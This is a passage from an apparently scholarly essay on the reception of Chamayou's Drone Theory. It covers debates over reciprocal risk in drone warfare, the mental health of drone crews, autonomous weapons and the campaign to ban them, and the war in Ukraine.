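4. Soldiers whom nobody can harm have nothing to defend themselves against, so they lose the right to kill.

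The paradox is that every army tries to protect its soldiers, but an army that fully succeeded would lose its justification for fighting. Kahn concluded that an army that runs no risk has to act as a police force, with different rules about when to fire and different bodies deciding whether to use force at all. The paradox is not specific to drones. Simpson (2015), in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, applies it to technologically enhanced soldiers, and the Hungarian colonel Attila Tarjáni (2025), in *A kockázatmentes háború paradoxona*, discusses it in relation to artificial intelligence and autonomous systems.

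McMahan replies with the case of humanitarian intervention. Soldiers who arrive in another country to stop a massacre are not yet under attack. On Kahn's account they may not fire first, whether with drones or rifles, so the killers could keep them from ever firing by ignoring them. Kahn does allow intervention where two sides are already fighting each other, but this does not cover the genocide of people who cannot resist, the case in which outside help matters most. McMahan thinks a theory with this result cannot be the correct account of killing in war. He is sympathetic to theorists who make the aims of a war central and ask whether a person is responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, whoever it endangers.

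Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes targeted killing, also rejects Kahn's central argument. But according to Chantal Lavallée (2021), in *Book review*, he finds Kahn's analysis a source of ideas for the ethics of drones. Sparrow's verdict carries some weight because he does not want to defend the strikes.

Neither Strawser nor Kasher seems to have answered Chamayou in print. McMahan's foreword is the closest thing to a reply from their side, although he wrote it before the book appeared and directed it at Kahn. Only part of it counts against Chamayou's argument, which rests on combatants granting each other the licence to kill and does not require each soldier to be defending himself. For example, troops who land to stop a massacre expose themselves to its perpetrators, so on Chamayou's principle they may fire first.

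A harder case for Chamayou is McMahan's example of a drone crew that can stop militiamen from killing the people of a village when no troops are near. It would be monstrous to make the crew hold its fire until somebody on its own side was in danger, so reciprocal risk cannot be a condition of all justified killing. Chamayou's defenders could answer that the crew is rescuing people under attack, as a police officer may also do. A soldier's licence is much wider, since it lets him kill a man asleep in a barracks. McMahan's example is therefore compatible with a narrower claim, that only this wider licence depends on reciprocal risk.

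### Risk to a soldier and risk across a war

Jeangène Vilmer had argued that artillerymen who fire from 70 kilometres away are also safe from the people they kill. The political scientist Neil Renic offers an answer in *Asymmetric Killing* (2020) by separating the danger to an individual soldier from what he calls structural reciprocal risk, the danger that each side's forces as a whole pose to the other's. An artilleryman may be safe while his army is still in danger. Paul Vicars, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, gives the example of barracks and supply convoys, which soldiers may attack even when nobody inside is threatening the attackers, because the people inside belong to a larger force that is dangerous. Renic is concerned with wars that one side fights in the "near-complete absence of physical risk" throughout the conflict zone.

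His test can give different results for the same crew doing the same work. When a crew in Nevada fired at the Taliban in 2010, it belonged to a force whose soldiers the Taliban could and did kill, so the structural condition held. The condition would fail if the United States sent only drones to a country and enemies there could not reach any American forces.

Renic largely escapes the charge of nostalgia because he treats the warrior ethos separately, having examined its history in *UAVs and the End of Heroism?* (2019). He finds that drones are gradually gaining acceptance by that standard, as snipers and bomber crews did before them. He can therefore grant nearly everything Clary and Jeangène Vilmer say about the past. His argument does not require courage or a fair fight. By Reynolds's figures, British machine guns killed 10,000 men at Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, while 50 British died.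 Even that battle would pass Renic's test, because the other side could kill British soldiers.

Omdurman also shows how little it takes to meet the test. If 50 deaths are enough, five might be, or even the possibility of one. Gregory pointed out that American special forces operated on the ground in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. It is hard to say whether their presence made those campaigns reciprocal. A government could also post a few soldiers within the enemy's reach simply to meet the condition, but that would not make its strikes more just.

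Renic argues that all three main accounts of just war presuppose structural risk. In Walzer's account, uniformed soldiers may kill one another because they belong to opposing classes of combatants that endanger each other. Contractarians see the rules of war as a bargain that both sides accept to keep war limited, but the weaker side gains little from a right to attack soldiers it cannot reach. McMahan's account fits Renic's claim less well. In his example, killers threaten villagers who cannot resist, and the rescuers' safety does not make the killers less liable to attack.

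Renic bases this case on just war theory, and it does not depend on Chamayou's work. Vicars compares Renic with Sparrow and Michael Gross, another critic of targeted killing, but does not mention Chamayou.

Vicars, a fellow of the US Air War College, thinks Renic blames the rules of war for a mistake about what counts as war. He argues that if killing only by drone does not fit the definition of war, the rules remain coherent, and the fault lies with anyone who uses them to justify the killing. He notes that Obama and his officials often defended strikes on individuals by citing the threat those people posed to Americans. Vicars regards this as a justification for international policing, which must be judged separately for each strike.

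He means this as a criticism of Renic, but he concedes much of what Kahn and Chamayou wanted. If the strikes are police work, the government may no longer kill people just for belonging to an enemy force, as soldiers may in war. In the volume that Lavallée reviews, Max Brookman-Byrne draws this conclusion about Yemen and Somalia, where he thinks the stricter rules of human rights law should apply to American strikes.

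A defender of targeted killing can still make a case under police rules. McMahan argues that the usual requirement of an imminent threat is a proxy for probability and necessity. Police normally have to wait because a distant threat is uncertain or because they can deal with it another way. But if the local authorities protect a committed terrorist, killing him early may be as necessary as shooting a murderer on a rampage. This argument might justify a strike on a known organiser of attacks, but it does not support signature strikes, in which the attackers do not know the target's name and so can seldom show that he is a committed terrorist or that killing him is the only way to stop him.

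Renic also warns that an enemy unable to reach soldiers will attack civilians instead. Olsthoorn cites a Pakistani Taliban commander who claimed that every drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families, though he had reason to exaggerate. Vicars replies that this argument may reverse cause and effect, since states send drones after these groups because they already attack civilians. He sees no reason to think that the groups would stop if soldiers were within their reach.

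### Risk as a restraint on governments

Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, treats the safety of drone crews as a source of temptation. He holds that the moral limits on targeted killing are the same whatever the weapon. He explains that he warned of this temptation earlier because drones carry few military risks or political consequences, and adds that American presidents relaxed the rules without public debate. His argument does not depend on fairness between combatants, so it would stand even if everything Brierley says about the aims of war were true.

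Chamayou makes a related argument about democracy, which *The Drone Penal Colony* traces to Immanuel Kant. In Kant's republic, the ruler needs the consent of the citizens who would risk their lives, and is therefore more cautious about going to war. Chamayou argues that the British Empire weakened this restraint by recruiting colonial troops, which let the population at home worry less, and that drones weaken it further by replacing soldiers with machines.

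The New Inquiry's reviewer objects that America's volunteer army had broken the link between citizens and war long before drones did. The end of conscription probably weakened that link, but did not break it. The eighteen Americans who died in Mogadishu in 1993 were volunteers, and Reynolds observes that their deaths were enough to force a retreat. A government that fights only with drones is not restrained by the risk of such deaths.

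Fear of casualties also keeps states out of wars they ought to fight. McMahan believes that drones are unambiguously good when used by people fighting a just war, and that they could make humanitarian intervention more likely. But he accepts that nobody can reserve them for such people, and that they also make aggression and targeted killing safer for those in the wrong. He therefore sees a trade-off between protecting soldiers who fight justly and deterring unjust attacks.

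## Scholarship and the campaign against autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Derek Gregory began his commentary on the book in 2013, more than a year before the English translation appeared. In *Danse macabre*, a later post on his blog, he explains that he wrote it for people who could not read French. He reasonably thinks the translation has not superseded his commentary, since he checks Chamayou's evidence as well as summarising it.

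### The mental health of drone crews

In Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 9*, Gregory examines Chamayou's claim that drone crews rarely suffer from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). An Associated Press story of August 2008 had spread the opposite idea. Its reporter, Scott Lindlaw, wrote that crews flying Predators over Iraq suffered some of the same stresses as soldiers on the battlefield, although none of the five people he interviewed said that the work had particularly troubled them. Chamayou suspected that such stories were meant to answer critics who accused the crews of a "PlayStation mentality", and to promote a new kind of heroism in which the operator risks his mind instead of his body.

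Chamayou relied on a lecture that Colonel Hernando Ortega, a senior Air Force medical officer, gave in February 2012. Ortega said that drone crews were under great stress, but traced most of it to long hours at a screen, changing shifts and the daily switch between war and home. He could think of only one sensor operator diagnosed with PTSD. Chamayou also argued that PTSD, by definition, affects people who undergo or witness a trauma, whereas drone crews inflict one.

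The definition supports Chamayou's argument less than he thought. Gregory quotes the 2013 edition of the American diagnostic manual, which also covers people who repeatedly see gruesome details on a screen as part of their job. That could include a crew that has to count the bodies after a strike. Chamayou left open whether another diagnosis applies to drone crews, "perpetration-induced traumatic stress", which the psychologist Rachel MacNair uses for people harmed by their own acts of killing.

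The surveys Gregory cites partly support Chamayou. Wayne Chappelle and two colleagues at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine put 4 per cent of active-duty drone pilots and sensor operators at high risk of PTSD. In March 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared 709 drone pilots with 5,526 pilots of manned aircraft. The drone pilots had considerably higher raw rates of anxiety, depression and similar disorders, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age, number of deployments and other factors. Gregory warns that people in the military have reasons to hide such problems. Comparing drone crews with other pilots also cannot show how they fare relative to infantry.

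PTSD therefore seems to have been uncommon among the crews, but Chamayou was wrong to treat the idea as absurd. Brandon Bryant, a former operator whose story he tells in the book, has been diagnosed with PTSD. The exact rate matters little for the argument about risk, because a crew traumatized by a strike has been hurt by its own act, and the people it was watching still had no way to fight back.

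Gregory also corrects Chamayou on medals. The Pentagon had proposed a decoration for people who influence a battle from far away, and Chamayou took this as a sign that the armed forces were redefining bravery. But the Pentagon expressly excluded acts of valour when it announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal in February 2013. People in Congress and the Air Force protested anyway, and the next defence secretary cancelled the medal in April. Gregory concludes from the episode that the military still distinguished good service from courage.

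### What other scholars took from the book

Gregory strengthened one of Chamayou's historical arguments. Clary and Jeangène Vilmer both objected that people have always tried to kill from a distance. The historian David Bell had already made this objection in an essay, and Chamayou had replied that writers who cite precedents for the drone leave out the colonial wars, in which Europeans killed people who had no means of hitting back. He therefore called the drone a weapon of "amnesiac postcolonial violence". Gregory added more colonial examples, including Britain's use of air power on India's North-West Frontier, in what is now Pakistan.

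He also thinks it fair to ask anyone who objects to killing from 7,500 miles away what distance they would accept, and is not sure how Chamayou would respond. Under the argument from reciprocity, no particular distance seems to matter, only whether the other side can reach its attackers.

Writers on autonomous weapons soon took up Chamayou's idea of the manhunt. *That Others May Die* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2018) shares its title with one of his chapters, which he had named after an unofficial patch for Reaper crews. The essay draws on his argument to claim that soldiers who withdraw from close combat no longer confront an enemy but hunt or slaughter him. It applies this claim to robots as well as drones, but acknowledges that robots had so far played only a marginal part in war.

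The media historian Anne-Katrin Weber takes up the book's account of pattern-of-life targeting in *Le dispositif du drone* (2019). She calls the book an essential reference in French and cites it, among other work, for the claim that identifying suspicious behaviour in signature strikes is almost entirely left to machines. Chamayou's own chapter does not go that far. It describes an American strike in Afghanistan on 2 September 2010 that was supposed to have killed a Taliban leader but killed Zabet Amanullah, a civilian working on an election campaign, and nine other people. Analysts had relied on SIM cards, intercepted calls and diagrams of who contacted whom, and special forces soldiers later said that they had been targeting the telephones and not the name. Chamayou objects that such diagrams count contacts without showing what they were about, but it was people who drew them up, trusted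 them and ordered the strike.

Weber corrects Chamayou, as Jeangène Vilmer had, by pointing out that the "unmanned" aircraft needs a great many people. She adds that they depend on satellites, cables and data centres. This makes it harder to treat the drone as a single object with a single effect, as Chamayou sometimes does.

Other readers saw the book as an early account of military automation. In December 2014, Progressive Geographies' *Theories and counter-theories of the drone* drew attention to a conference paper by Patrick Crogan, who had written a book on war and simulation. Crogan grouped Chamayou with Gregory and the architect Eyal Weizman as theorists who thought armed drones were the "avant-garde" of a general move towards autonomous robots. Chamayou expected such a move but denied that it was happening by itself.

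### Robots that decide for themselves

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Chamayou discusses such weapons in the last chapter before the epilogue. He begins with the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who observed in 1944, of the flying bombs Germany was launching at London, that it took a great deal of human energy to create a weapon with no human subject in it. Chamayou concludes that automation happens because people plan it and work for it, and that those who call it inevitable are hiding their own part in it.

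His main opponent is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. He reasons that robots feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge, so they would not commit the crimes that these emotions drive soldiers to commit. In Arkin's design, one program proposes a lethal action and another, a kind of artificial conscience, checks it against the laws of war translated into formal logic. If the action would break a rule, the robot does not carry it out.

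Chamayou first objects that letting a machine decide to kill puts homicide on the same level as destroying a thing, which denies human dignity. His second objection concerns responsibility. The law of armed conflict separates the weapon, a thing, from the combatant, a person who can answer for using it, and an autonomous weapon is both. If such a weapon commits a war crime, the commander says that he never gave the order, the state that owns the robot blames a manufacturing fault, and the manufacturer blames the programmers. Putting the robot on trial would be as senseless as executing a pig for infanticide, as happened in Normandy in 1386. The only person who directly triggered the killing may be the victim, whose movements set off the weapon as a footstep sets off a landmine.

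The roboticists have an answer to this, which Chamayou explains with an example from traffic law. A state can fine drivers for speeding or fit every car with a device that limits its speed. Similarly, they argue, if the laws of war are built into the robot, there will be no crime and nobody to punish. Chamayou replies that engineers can only put rules into a program, and that anyone who controls the robot can delete or rewrite them and still have the dangerous machine. He thinks the promise of an ethical robot makes people more willing to accept a killer robot.

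Chamayou draws on the roboticist Noel Sharkey for a stronger objection, which applies even if nobody tampers with the program. A command to attack only legitimate targets means nothing until someone specifies what counts as a target. Likewise, a program that weighs civilian deaths against military advantage needs a threshold, which a person has to set. In 2003 the American planners of the invasion of Iraq used software called "bugsplat" to estimate how many civilians each air raid would kill. It predicted more than 30 deaths for each of 22 planned raids, or over 660 in total. By Chamayou's account, General Tommy Franks told his staff to go ahead with all 22.

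A robot with the same estimates and a high enough threshold would also have approved the raids, without any malfunction. Arkin hopes to prevent the atrocities that frightened or vengeful soldiers commit, but this danger comes from commanders who decide in advance how many deaths are acceptable. Autonomy would give those commanders more power, because one value entered in a program can determine whether thousands of later attacks are approved. Chamayou therefore expects subordinates to lose control to their superiors, and rejects the familiar fear that "man" will lose it to "the machine".

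In his final argument, Chamayou worries that robots will never rebel, as they tend to do in films. He retells a story about the Paris uprising of July 1830, in which a duke orders the National Guard to fire on the insurgents. The guardsmen refuse, so he orders the troops to fire on the guardsmen, and the troops refuse too. He then orders someone to fire on the troops, but nobody is left to do it. Even a tyrant depends on people who can stop cooperating. An army of robots would remove that dependence, and with it a restraint on violence that no law provides. The value of that restraint depends on how often soldiers refuse, and many have carried out atrocious orders.

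### Jeangène Vilmer against a ban

By 2014 campaigners were asking governments to ban autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. In *Terminator Ethics*, Jeangène Vilmer (2014) argued for regulating them instead. He called the move towards military robots inevitable, a word Chamayou distrusts.

Jeangène Vilmer thinks opponents who appeal to human dignity never define it or explain how a machine violates it. He asks why it should matter morally whether a human or a machine kills a lawful target. He reports that the philosopher Robert Sparrow, pressed on this point at a conference, accepted that the atomic bombing of Hiroshima respected its victims' dignity more than any autonomous weapon would, because the bomber had a crew. Sparrow was not defending the bombing, but his answer shows how little protection a human presence gives. Jeangène Vilmer concedes that responsibility would become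 more complicated to assign, but he still thinks courts could hold the state liable and could prosecute commanders, programmers or manufacturers.

He is surprisingly critical of Arkin's programme. He writes that roboticists reduce the law to "if it is a civilian, don't shoot", when soldiers may lawfully shoot a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities and may not shoot a combatant who is out of action. Proportionality is even harder for a machine to judge, because it depends on a strategic and political context that the machine has no information about. But he thinks it unfair to demand perfection, because humans often break these rules too. He adopts a standard that the American ethicist George Lucas named the "Arkin test", under which an army may deploy a robot that obeys the law at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances. If a robot passes, Strawser's principle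 of unnecessary risk makes using it a duty, because it spares soldiers from danger.

He proposes practical safeguards. Armies should use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and anti-aircraft batteries, and only where there are few civilians, such as under water, at sea or in space. In doubtful cases, the weapon should stop and refer the decision to a human, who should also be able to switch off its ability to fire. These limits deal well with the fear that a robot will mistake a farmer for a fighter, since a weapon used only against submarines does not have to tell the two apart.

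They deal less well with Chamayou's other arguments. Jeangène Vilmer believes that no state would field a weapon that killed too many civilians, because doing so would be illegal and against its own interest. The 22 raids on Iraq count against this claim. The Arkin test has a similar gap, because a robot may apply a threshold as faithfully as any officer even when the threshold is far too high. Jeangène Vilmer accepts Chamayou's point that compassion may lead a soldier to refuse a criminal order that a machine would carry out, but answers that every weapon can be misused and that this is no reason to ban it. But other weapons still need people willing to misuse them, and an army of robots would need far fewer.

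### The book and the campaign for a ban

The campaign against autonomous weapons began before *Drone Theory*. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had been working on the subject since 2009, and Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its case against killer robots, in November 2012. A month later, *Robots létaux autonomes* (Jeangène Vilmer 2012) introduced French diplomats to the debate. Some of the influence ran from the campaign to Chamayou, as his use of Sharkey shows.

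Henrietta Cullinan, a writer and peace activist, reviewed *Drone Theory* for Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones. She found the book fruitful in discussions with fellow activists and especially recommended the part on political bodies. She was struck there by the step from a soldier's private refusal to shoot to a public one, which she heard echoed in the anti-war slogan "Not in our name". She admitted that some of the arguments would be hard to use at a street vigil, and suggested that peace groups discuss a couple of chapters at a roundtable. The Transnational Institute's essay *Drone* also quotes Chamayou on the invulnerability of those who use armed drones.

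Both of these documented uses mainly concern remotely flown drones. Campaigners against autonomous weapons seem to have seldom cited *Drone Theory* directly, and resemblances are easier to find. Ray Acheson, who directed the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), opened a statement to a UN meeting in April 2016 with Simone Weil's advice to examine the means of war and not just its ends. Chamayou starts from the same idea, but the statement credits Weil directly, and Acheson could have found it in Weil's work. In *The ethics of action*, Acheson (2015) had warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier to resort to force, and had recorded campaigners' view that these weapons were not inevitable. Chamayou says much the same, but so did many others who opposed them.

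The UN talks began in May 2014 with an informal meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group later took over the talks and was due to report to the convention's review conference in 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement.

### Ukraine as a test

Chamayou wrote about a powerful state striking people who had no air force. In 2025 Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, argued that the war in Ukraine did not at first fit this description. Russia invaded with armoured columns and artillery barrages, and soldiers sheltered in trenches much as they had in the First World War. By 2025 both armies were mass-producing drones and had filled the front with them. Operators many kilometres away steered small explosive drones into vehicles, fortified positions and individual soldiers.

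The war counts against any claim that drones by their nature make risk one-sided. Each army can kill the other's soldiers, so the war easily meets the condition Renic sets for a war as a whole, even though a soldier in a trench cannot reach the operator chasing him. Chamayou had partly foreseen this. His chapter on the drone's vulnerabilities noted that it needs control of the air, which American forces had only because their enemies lacked effective defences. He quoted the Air Force general David Deptula, who admitted that without such control most drones of the time would "start falling from the sky like rain". He also expected such a cheap weapon to spread, and warned that hobbyists' drones could be turned into bombs. The one-sidedness he condemned was therefore a feature of particular campaigns.

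Chamayou's claim about hunting holds up better as a description, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's own account closely matches his manhunt. It describes zones where "hunters" look for individual soldiers. Men stay under cover for weeks, and many of the wounded die because drones also seek out the vehicles that come to evacuate them.

In Ukraine, both armies use drones to hunt individuals, mostly soldiers at the front. Nobody has to infer from telephone calls that a man holding a trench is a combatant. Chamayou treated the hunt as the opposite of the duel, and took its presence as a sign that a campaign was no longer a war. But the fighting in Ukraine is still a contest between two armies, so pursuit alone cannot show that a killing falls outside war. His case against the American strikes therefore has to rest on who the targets were, where they were killed, and whether they had any way of fighting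 back.
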